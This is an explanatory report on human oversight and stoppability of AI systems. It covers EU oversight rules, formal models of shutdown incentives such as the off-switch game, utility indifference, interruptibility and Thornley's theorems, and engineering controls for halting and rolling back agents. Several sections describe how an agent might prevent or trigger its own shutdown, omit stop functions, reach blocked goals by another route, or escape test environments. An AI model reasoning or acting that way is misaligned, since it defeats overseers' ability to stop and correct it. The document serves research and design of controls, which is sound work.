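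The EDPS says that where staff rely heavily on software's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply effective oversight to it. This would close a common loophole, since organisations sometimes claim that a decision is not automated because software only recommends and a person decides. The presumption places the burden on the organisation that benefits from the software, and avoids the need to prove what a particular employee was thinking.

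The reply is good, but it mostly lists what should be in place. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results, as human involvement that prevents or reduces harm and improves decisions. Yet an organisation could meet all four conditions on paper without measuring whether its overseers catch any errors. The conditions are necessary, and the Polish case shows how badly oversight fails without them. Evidence is needed to tell whether they are also sufficient, and neither the Act nor the regulator has provided it.

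Other bodies are working on the missing detail. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on applying Article 14, and the international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems. Harmonised European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical solutions for providers. The European Union gave the delay in these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Providers may have to guarantee effective oversight by the end of 2027 even if there is still no agreed way to measure it.

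## What mathematical models show about AI that can be switched off

A stop button is of little use if the AI system it controls has a reason and the means to keep people from pressing it. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out when such a reason arises and whether a designer can remove it. Most models treat an AI system as an agent that assigns a number, called utility or reward, to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected total. Saying that the agent "prefers" an option means only that its calculation ranks that option higher, not that it has feelings.

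### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that doesn't. This incentive to avoid shutdown arises without anyone programming it in, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other definite goal.

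A simple program is easy to shut down with a button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that the difficulty begins only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider interfering with the button or the people who would press it. The reasoning also depends on how the agent views those people. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it holds if the agent treats its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value.

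*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) examines how likely a trained agent is to avoid being shut down. Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well but assign different rewards in new situations. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can either shut down for good or move to a state it can revisit repeatedly, and that it values future rewards almost as much as present ones. A reward function that favours shutdown must then give a higher reward to being off than to the other state. Swapping the two rewards produces a function that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. If there are nine such revisitable states, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that do not, so at most one in ten of the functions that fit the training favours shutdown.

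This result applies to a real agent only if training is equally likely to produce any function that fits. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds that implausible. A person who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. Current models also apply much of what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad raises the same objection to the 2021 work by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Krakovna and Kramar built on. He argues that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave.

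Thorstad's objection seems right about the counting. He also points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which might be respect for what people want. The coffee argument is therefore best read as a warning about agents that pursue a fixed goal and give no weight to anything else.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine whose goal is to serve a person whose preferences it does not fully know. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which is worth some amount U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by telling the person what it proposes to do and waiting for them to either permit the action or switch it off. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

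A faultless person permits the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Without the person, the machine can only choose the better of acting and switching off on the basis of the average. Its gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The gain is never negative, because the person decides case by case and the machine has to make one choice for all cases. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

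Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2. Deferring to a faultless person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since the person blocks every bad action. If the person errs one time in five, they permit only 80% of the good actions and let through 20% of the bad ones, and deferring is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2. The machine still does best to defer. The result changes if the machine is more confident:

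| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to a person who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

At 95% confidence, acting has a higher expected value than deferring to the fallible person, so the machine no longer defers. With this person, it stops deferring at about 89%. A stop order from someone who errs one time in five would lower the machine's confidence only from 95% to about 83%, and acting would still have an expected value of 4.8.

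The machine acts on its confidence whether or not it is justified, so an overconfident machine stops deferring in the cases where it most needs correction. If the true probability is 0.6 but the machine estimates it at 0.95, it will act and lose 2 on average, although deferring would have gained 3.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

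σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how well the person's decisions track the value of the action. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the interruptions came at random, like lightning. If the person's decisions are unrelated to U, the first term vanishes and deferring never pays.

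Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

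### When the machine's model is wrong or the person knows less

The result depends on the machine correctly representing what it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this condition. A risky action is equally likely to gain the person 2 or lose them 50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates a gain of 54 where the person would lose 50. Learning more about the person doesn't help, because the faulty function rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases.

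The faulty machine therefore ignores an instruction to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases and outweighs anything they could gain in the others. Carey then hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. The person can now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average rises to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works, the losses return.

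Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that it should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors. This is a strong objection to machines that obey only if their reward function is sound, because people most need an off switch when something else, such as the reward function, has gone wrong.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why the machine might not defer. It might not value learning, since the rule that free information never hurts depends on how an agent makes decisions. Even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring will teach it what the person wants.

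In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. Each combination is equally likely. Code that matches the operating system scores 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Modern code crashes version 1.0 and scores −5, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0 and scores −1.

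If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and permit on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff is 7/4. Under the best policy, the machine therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person makes no errors and both have exactly the same payoffs.

Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer to a person without loss if the person knows everything the machine knows. If the person lacks some of that knowledge, telling them more can make it optimal for the machine to defer less often. A designer therefore cannot assume that a better dashboard will give the machine more reason to defer.

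The original game also leaves out the demand that oversight makes on human attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) deducts one amount for the machine's question and another for the person's review, so asking is worthwhile only if the expected value of the correction exceeds the sum of the two. In the worked example, a machine with 95% confidence gains only 1 by deferring to a faultless person, so it will act alone if the deductions total more than 1.

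*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a condition under which more autonomy is safe. If the interests of the agent and the person are linked in a particular way (technically, if the two play a Markov potential game), any move towards autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. Designers could aim for this condition, but they would still have to show that it holds for a real agent and a real person.

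### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction. They wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also make sure that anything it builds shuts down when the button is pressed. Until someone presses it, the agent should do its normal work.

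One model gives the agent two utility functions, U_N for the normal task and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to apply U_N until someone presses the shutdown button and U_S afterwards. But the agent then gains by preventing the press if the reward for shutdown is too low, and by causing it if the reward is too high. In the second case, it might behave alarmingly so that people shut it down.

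Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adds a payment that balances the two. For each action a that the agent might take beforehand, it receives after a press

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

on top of U_S. This compensates the agent for the work it can no longer do and subtracts what it expects to receive for shutting down. The agent then expects the same total with or without a press, so it will not pay anything to change the probability of one. Once someone presses the button, f(a) is fixed, and the agent does best by shutting down.

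The same balance removes any reason to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for construction machinery. Suppose the job is worth 100 if the agent leaves out the stop function and 99 if it makes the effort to include it, and U_S gives −1,000 if someone presses the button and the machinery keeps moving, and 0 if it stops. Without the stop function, the compensating term after a press is 100 + 1,000, so the total is 100, compared with 99 if the function is included. The agent therefore leaves it out, and would do so however large the penalty, because the compensating term always cancels it.

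The agent also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly, because before a press it judges its actions only by the cases where the button isn't pressed. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent first builds a device that presses the button on tails, the only cases left without a press are heads, so it calculates a value of 10.

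Soares and colleagues thought a different form of reasoning might solve the problem with the coin, but they found the neglected switch harder to fix. Telling the agent to preserve the switch at all costs doesn't work, because it might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They called the problem wide open and stressed that their model was a toy for studying incentives rather than a design for a real button.

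### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether repeated interruptions teach an agent to avoid them. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going out drops to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by staying indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

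Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After every step they correct an estimate, using the reward the agent has just received plus a discounted value for what comes next. They differ in that last part:

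- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent discounts future rewards by half at each step. It can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move to a place where it earns 1 per step, which is worth 2. But if it moves, an operator interrupts at least half the time and forces an action that earns nothing. This reduces the value of moving to 1.75 or less, which is below the value of staying.

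Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning leaves them out, still values the move at 2 and goes back after each interruption. A small change repairs Sarsa so that, after an interruption, it corrects its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this version passes too.

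The proofs describe the agent's behaviour in the long run and allow the button to fail before then. If operators always interrupted the agent in some situation, it might never learn what to do there, so the agent obeys a press only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1. For an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment, Orseau and Armstrong set that probability at 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps. The agent would then obey 90% of presses after about 22,000 steps, but would need more than 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. No operator would accept such a button on a dangerous machine. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability can rise faster.

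An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown it knows about in advance, such as one scheduled for 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that getting an agent to prepare for such shutdowns may require a completely different solution. They also assumed that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later extended the idea to groups of agents. For today's systems, the most important gap concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use to train language models. These methods adjust behaviour directly, without a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes policy gradient with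 Sarsa as unsafe in its basic form, though a simple change sometimes fixes it.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024). They suggest that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

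The first theorem concerns an agent that can make the button more or less likely to be pressed, or leave it alone. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the theorem. Most are ordinary consistency requirements, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The most contentious assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its choices, not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one, and will reliably cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

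Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A request also gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not regard obeying and disobeying as equivalent. Thorstad argues that anyone who concludes that shutdown is difficult must also show that the agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

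His reply is persuasive for the case he has in mind, where people urgently warn an agent that it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. It is weaker for ordinary failures. A routine order to halt a batch of payments is not strong evidence of disaster, and the worked example showed that such an order may do little to change a confident machine's calculation. The reply also relies on the agent caring about human wishes, but a stop button should work even when training has failed to make it care.

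The theorem applies only to an agent that prefers one of the two outcomes, so Thornley's own proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers doing more work in an hour to doing less, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An extra dollar in pay will decide the matter for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but not for someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music. A missing preference should therefore be more robust than utility indifference, which depends on an exact balance that a small gain can upset.

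Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, according to Thorstad. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds with a button that extended the game. The training rewarded each agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, and for choosing evenly between the possible game lengths. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad objects that the trained agent gives up too much reward. If the short game offers one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects two. The trained agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, and the gap can grow without limit as the long game offers more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Part of the loss is intended, since an agent that does not prolong its own operation will sometimes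 stop before the work is done. A more serious concern is that the trained agent still extends its own running time in half the games, so choosing at random is a much weaker safeguard than obeying an order to stop.

### Ranking safety above the task

Other proposals keep the agent's preferences complete but don't allow some of them to be traded off against others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result of Soares and colleagues by showing that no single reward function can satisfy all five of their requirements in every problem where the agent can shut down, rewire itself or do something catastrophic. The paper then proposes several separate rewards in strict order, so that the agent uses its task reward only to choose among actions that the safety rewards have not ruled out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean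 Utilities* (2025) argues for a related idea, a non-Archimedean utility, under which no amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a higher one.

The ranking removes the trade-off that caused the trouble with the construction machinery, because no saving on the job can justify a stop function that doesn't work. Microsoft's draft code similarly ranks human control above finishing a task. But the earlier warning about preserving a switch at all costs still applies. Almost any action might slightly affect an agent's ability to shut down, and an agent that took every such effect seriously might never get to its task. A designer has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore, and could get this wrong.

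Conitzer considers reversing the usual aim by making shutdown the agent's main goal. The agent does useful work only because it cannot reach its own off switch. Developers would put it in a deliberately weak sandbox, with the switch just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. Any capability that would worry them should also let the agent reach the switch. For example, if they fear it will gain unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits.

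Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this plan would never create a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, a lower level is already enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system at an intermediate level before building a more powerful one.
- That system does press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

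Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last one is about how people behave, which no theorem can guarantee. After its product has switched itself off for the third time, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again instead of stopping. Conitzer also warns that society might come to depend on a successful system that later finds its switch and shuts itself off.

### What the halting problem rules out

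Some researchers argue that controlling a sufficiently powerful AI is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made this argument using the theory of computation. They relied on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish.

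Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program would cause harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker could solve the halting problem for any harmless program. Turing's result therefore rules out such a checker.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must answer correctly for every program. Engineers don't need such a checker to build a particular system that people can stop. It is easy to prove that a program that counts to a thousand will finish, and engineers can use only designs for which they have such a proof. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It would also reject some harmless programs, but that may be acceptable.

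A switch can also work without anyone predicting what a program will do. A timer that cuts a machine's power after an hour stops any program running on it, however unpredictable. The timer doesn't prevent harm done within the hour or stop a copy running elsewhere. These serious limits are engineering problems and don't follow from Turing's theorem.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the wider claim that people cannot fully control an AI much more capable than themselves. He draws on impossibility results from several fields and on a paradox. If someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey, it cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. The paradox shows that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but an order to stop contains no such contradiction, so a machine could still obey every order to stop. Yampolskiy may be right that a much more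 capable system might find ways around any control, but this is a prediction that no theorem establishes.

### From idealised agents to trained models

The proofs apply to agents whose goals and beliefs someone has written down, but nobody writes down the utility function of a large language model. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training. They cannot look up the probability it assigns to an action being good or the weight it gives to a stop order, so they cannot check whether it meets the conditions of the off-switch game.

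Conitzer describes how this could defeat even an explicit instruction. Suppose a user tells a model that its main goal is to shut down quickly, with some other task as a fallback. If earlier training or higher-ranking instructions have led the model to complete every objective, it might delay the shutdown until it has finished the task. The user has stated the goal correctly, but other influences also affect what the model does.

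The negative results carry over to more complicated systems better than the positive ones, though only to a limited extent. Soares and colleagues found that a plausible method fails in a model with three time steps, so a developer who wants to use it in a far more complicated system has to explain why it would work there. The failure doesn't show that a trained model will resist shutdown. Training might produce a model that accepts correction for reasons the mathematical models leave out. *The Veto Variable* describes it as plausible that rewarding deference makes corrigibility stable, and presents its own view as a conjecture.

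Proofs are most useful for the parts of a system that people write themselves, such as Carey's small shutdown module. Engineers could in principle verify the module's code and confirm that the model's actions have to pass through it. They have to test the model itself by giving it stop orders under many different conditions and recording what it does.

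## How engineers design a system that can be stopped and repaired

Engineers can decide which accounts a large language model uses, which connections its requests pass through, and who can cut them, even though they cannot write down the model's goals. Most countermeasures work through these choices. They differ in how much they stop and what they leave running. A single stop button is rarely enough for an AI agent that has delegated work, scheduled jobs and sent messages to other people's systems.

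### What a system needs before anyone can control it

ISO and IEC, two bodies that set international engineering standards, published the technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. It is mainly guidance for people who design and use AI systems, and it treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

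ISO/IEC require a controllable AI system to show a controller enough of its state to be controlled, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, but not the AI system itself. ISO/IEC therefore regard a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the work and one that makes the first controllable.

A state is a stage of the system's operation. For an agent that pays invoices, the states might be reading an invoice, waiting for approval, sending a payment, and paused. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff (in logs, for instance), and be reachable through defined operations.

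A conveyor belt meets these demands easily, but a deep learning model may always have states that nobody has identified, because, as ISO/IEC concede, nobody can fully determine its possible outputs in advance. ISO/IEC also class uncertain states as unsafe, so by their definition an operator who cannot tell what an agent is doing should assume that it is in an unsafe state, even if it has done no harm so far.

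A change of state can begin with a controller's command, a condition inside the system or an outside event. The system then starts internal operations, such as saving its data, and may have to adjust as its surroundings react, as when a vehicle speeds up and meets greater air resistance. If the change fails, the system may return to its original state and try again. Anyone who measures how quickly a stop command works should therefore measure the time until the system is stable in its new state, not just until the screen shows that the command was sent.

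### From slowing an agent to repairing the damage

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges countermeasures as a "containment ladder". It runs from limiting the rate of an agent's actions, through isolating sensitive resources, to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The lower rungs cause less disruption if the alarm is false, but they leave more of the system running.

Operators can slow an agent by limiting how often it uses its tools. To do this, they need a point outside the agent through which every request passes. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from the Singaporean authority IMDA, recommends a proxy, an intermediate server that can inspect outgoing requests, limit their rate or refuse them. Slowing does not stop the agent, but it reduces how much the agent can do before people take a stronger step. The limit has to cover the total activity of everything the agent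 starts, because ten sub-agents that may each act once every ten seconds can together act once a second.

Pausing holds back an agent's next actions and keeps its place in the task so that it can resume. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a gap in how pausing works in five frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. When an agent requested several actions in parallel and one needed a person's approval, the others could take effect while the operator was still deciding, or even after a rejection. The five frameworks schedule work in four different ways, so a single programming error cannot explain the gap. The gap closed when every effect had to pass through an external gate, which held the parallel actions during the pause and let none through after a rejection. Pausing does not undo earlier effects or cancel jobs that the agent has already scheduled elsewhere.

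Redirecting gives the agent a new instruction without ending its task. It suits an agent that is doing the right job in the wrong way, and it wastes less work than a shutdown. However, the model has to interpret the new instruction and follow it, so redirecting depends on corrigibility more than any other countermeasure does. A correction may also come too late, after the agent has finished the task badly, or too early, before the agent has finished processing what it was doing (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). Sub-agents will keep following the old instruction unless the new one reaches them.

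Blocking stops particular actions and lets the rest through. A system may check each command against a list of permitted ones, use an automated classifier or ask a person. IMDA advises developers to enforce approval in the system itself where possible, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is not fail-safe. One test it suggests is to ask the agent to clean up a folder. The agent should show what it intends to delete and wait for approval.

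A filter blocks only actions that somebody has thought to forbid. If it examines one action at a time, it may also miss two steps that are harmless separately but harmful together. The agent keeps running after an action is blocked, and Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard an agent that reaches a blocked goal by another route.

An operator can withdraw an agent's access by revoking its passwords, keys and permissions. The agent still runs but can no longer use the services they protect. This works best if the agent has its own accounts, because revoking a password it shares with an employee also locks out the employee. IMDA also recommends that the agent never hold a real key. Instead, the agent sends a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with a key from a secure store for that request only. The operator can then withdraw access at the proxy without searching for copies of the key.

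If an agent does hold keys, a stored key may keep working after the operator has changed the policy. A key that is valid for an hour could still work for most of that hour after the operator withdraws it. The agent may also have used its original keys to open other accounts or obtain more keys, so Carlucci and colleagues require operators to find and remove those too.

One of the three countermeasures in the Japanese draft of 2017 is to cut the agent off from networks, which blocks all its connections at once, including any that nobody knew about. This works only if every connection passes through a point that the operator controls. IMDA warns that ordinary software containers may not isolate an agent well enough, because they share parts of the underlying operating system. A disconnected agent can still change or delete local files, and cloud services will still run whatever it has already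 scheduled with them.

Cutting a system's connection can also backfire if the operator's commands travel over it. ISO/IEC name interrupted communication as one cause of an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or execute instructions. The operator therefore needs a separate connection to the system before cutting the main one.

Shutting down an agent ends its process. An unresponsive process may never exit when the operator requests it, so the operating system or cloud platform must be able to end it by force. The shutdown command can also go to the wrong copy of the agent, or to a machine where the process is no longer running.

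Ending the agent's own process may leave other processes running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers tests of agents, gives the examples of work delegated to another agent, an action scheduled for later and a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can also start a new process if a program is set to launch when the agent's regular signal fails to arrive. The operator has to disable that program before stopping the agent.

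*Safe AI Evaluation* proposes a shutdown controller that works from records of everything the agents have started. The agents cannot alter these records. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, then checks for anything that could continue or restart. The plan is sound, but it depends on the quality of the records and on services that allow someone to cancel a task from outside.

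Rollback undoes effects that have already occurred, which stopping cannot do. It is easiest when engineers have prepared for it, for example by saving earlier versions of files or by bundling an agent's actions into groups that people can reverse as a unit, which Google Cloud calls "agent undo stacks". Databases often use atomic operations, which happen either completely or not at all, so an interruption cannot leave one half done.

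An email that has arrived or a payment that has gone through cannot be undone. At most, someone can compensate for it with a correction or a refund, and the recipient or other software may already have acted on the email. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require operators to trace a faulty output and everything that used it, including programs already in service.

Repair removes the cause of a failure so that it doesn't recur. Restarting the agent may not achieve this, because a harmful instruction stored in long-term memory, such as OpenClaw's, can survive a restart. IMDA advises operators to rebuild the agent from a clean image (a stored copy they know to be sound) and to review its memory, connected storage and outside services separately. A correction that overlooks the side effects of the original fault can also add new ones. If an agent has caused losses because it was too capable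 for its safeguards, Carlucci and colleagues would keep it switched off until someone has tested the safeguards against the abilities it showed.

### Keeping the stop beyond the agent's reach

Most agents work in a loop. The model produces an output, software carries out any action it requests, and the result goes back to the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys what ends the loop in 17 widely used frameworks. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the loop normally ends when the model produces an output without requesting a tool. In some others, the model calls a special tool to finish. Several frameworks also impose an external limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

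It is sensible to let the model's output determine when an ordinary task ends, because the model usually has the most information about whether the work is complete. In an emergency, this would make the stop depend on the component that may have failed. Typing "stop" into the chat has the same problem, because the model still has to act on the message.

This is why IMDA wants the kill switch on a separate control plane. Limits on outgoing connections should run there too, and so should logging, because people need a reliable record to know what to undo. But a separate control plane is still software and can have faults. Some models have already got out of test environments their developers believed were isolated. Engineers should therefore test the separation with the most capable model that will run behind it, and again when they replace that model.

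Several parties have to supply these mechanisms. Under the interruptibility principle agreed in Singapore in 2026, developers build a shutdown mechanism that works outside the agent's reasoning, deployers decide when to use it, and whoever controls the agent's environment (the deployer, the cloud platform or both) reverses the effects of the agent's actions. Developers should also let operators slow, pause, redirect or isolate an agent without ending the whole task. Platforms should keep each session's memory and resources separate and clear them when the session ends.

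This division is reasonable because no single party can do all of it. A developer can cut off access to the model but usually cannot close a customer's bank connection. The customer can close it but cannot inspect the platform's machines. However, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that control over agents is so divided that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Even if all three parties act, scheduled jobs will still run if none of them has a list of those jobs.

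Even within one company, it may be unclear who can order a stop. Carlucci and colleagues used the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers, other public documents and the law to record who holds each power. The documents name an executive who may authorise the internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but nobody who may pause, restrict or reroute a model's use. Companies may well have assigned this power internally, but outsiders cannot check, and who holds it should be clear before an emergency.

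### Selective shutdown and human fallback

Shutting down a whole service because one part has failed can do more harm than the failure. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), controllability means the ability to contain a failure and recover from it while halting as little of the service as possible. Operators might stop a single module, switch to another model, remove contaminated data or disconnect one outside service. They would use a separate control interface that has higher privileges and keeps working during the failure.

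The Institute pairs controllability with observability, the ability to see what the system is doing and why. Operators need control to stop a failure, but they tend to overreact if they cannot see which part to stop. In one of the Institute's invented scenarios, a company's planning agent reads a report that contains a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment. Ideally, the response system isolates that one process and blocks the order while the rest of the business continues. The scenario illustrates the aim but does not show that anyone has achieved it.

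*AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) adds a human fallback. Operators stop only the affected components, and people take over that work so the service continues. This makes a stop easier to order, because customers still get an answer, but it requires available people who know the job. Suppose an agent answers 600 enquiries an hour and a trained employee can answer 10. A full fallback needs 60 employees, which few firms would keep after automating the work. A more realistic plan might have six people handle the most urgent tenth of enquiries while the others wait.

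Selective shutdown also depends on a correct diagnosis. If operators isolate the wrong module, the faulty one keeps running, and they may believe they have dealt with the problem. In the longer term, the Institute proposes that another AI system infer the cause and choose the smallest intervention that would contain the fault. This would be faster than a human investigation, but, as with the AI supervisors in the Japanese draft of 2017, somebody must first establish that the system is trustworthy. Until then, it seems safer to stop everything connected to a serious fault that nobody can locate.

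### Handing over control

A human fallback requires a control transfer, which ISO/IEC define as a change in who holds a system's control points. These are the parts of the system's interface through which someone can control it, such as a switch or a software function. During a transfer, one controller takes over a set of control points and another releases them. The transfer does not itself change what the system does, so the new controller still has to give a command.

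If the automated system releases control before the person has taken it, nobody is in control for a while. If both hold control at once, they may issue conflicting commands. ISO/IEC allow for a confirmation when the new controller takes over, which helps with the first problem if the old controller waits for that confirmation before releasing control.

For ISO/IEC, the cost of control consists of the time, space, energy and materials it uses and its effects on the surroundings. They treat the cost of transferring control separately. The distinction is useful because an action that takes a second may need a transfer that takes a minute. For example, a person who takes over an agent's correspondence with a supplier can send a message quickly, but first has to find out what the agent has promised.

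When control passes from an automated system to a person, the person may not know, for example, whether a payment went through before the system stopped, and the system may be unable to detect whether anyone has accepted responsibility. ISO/IEC advise designers to remove this uncertainty where they can and otherwise to reduce it. The system could show which actions it has completed, which are in progress and which it has not started. Designers would need experiments to find out whether a person can absorb this information in time.

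### A hazard analysis of coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues examined how these parts work together at a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Their main tool for studying stop commands was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers also use in other safety-critical industries. The analyst first identifies the losses that an organisation wants to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it too early, too late or out of order, or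 to end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could happen.

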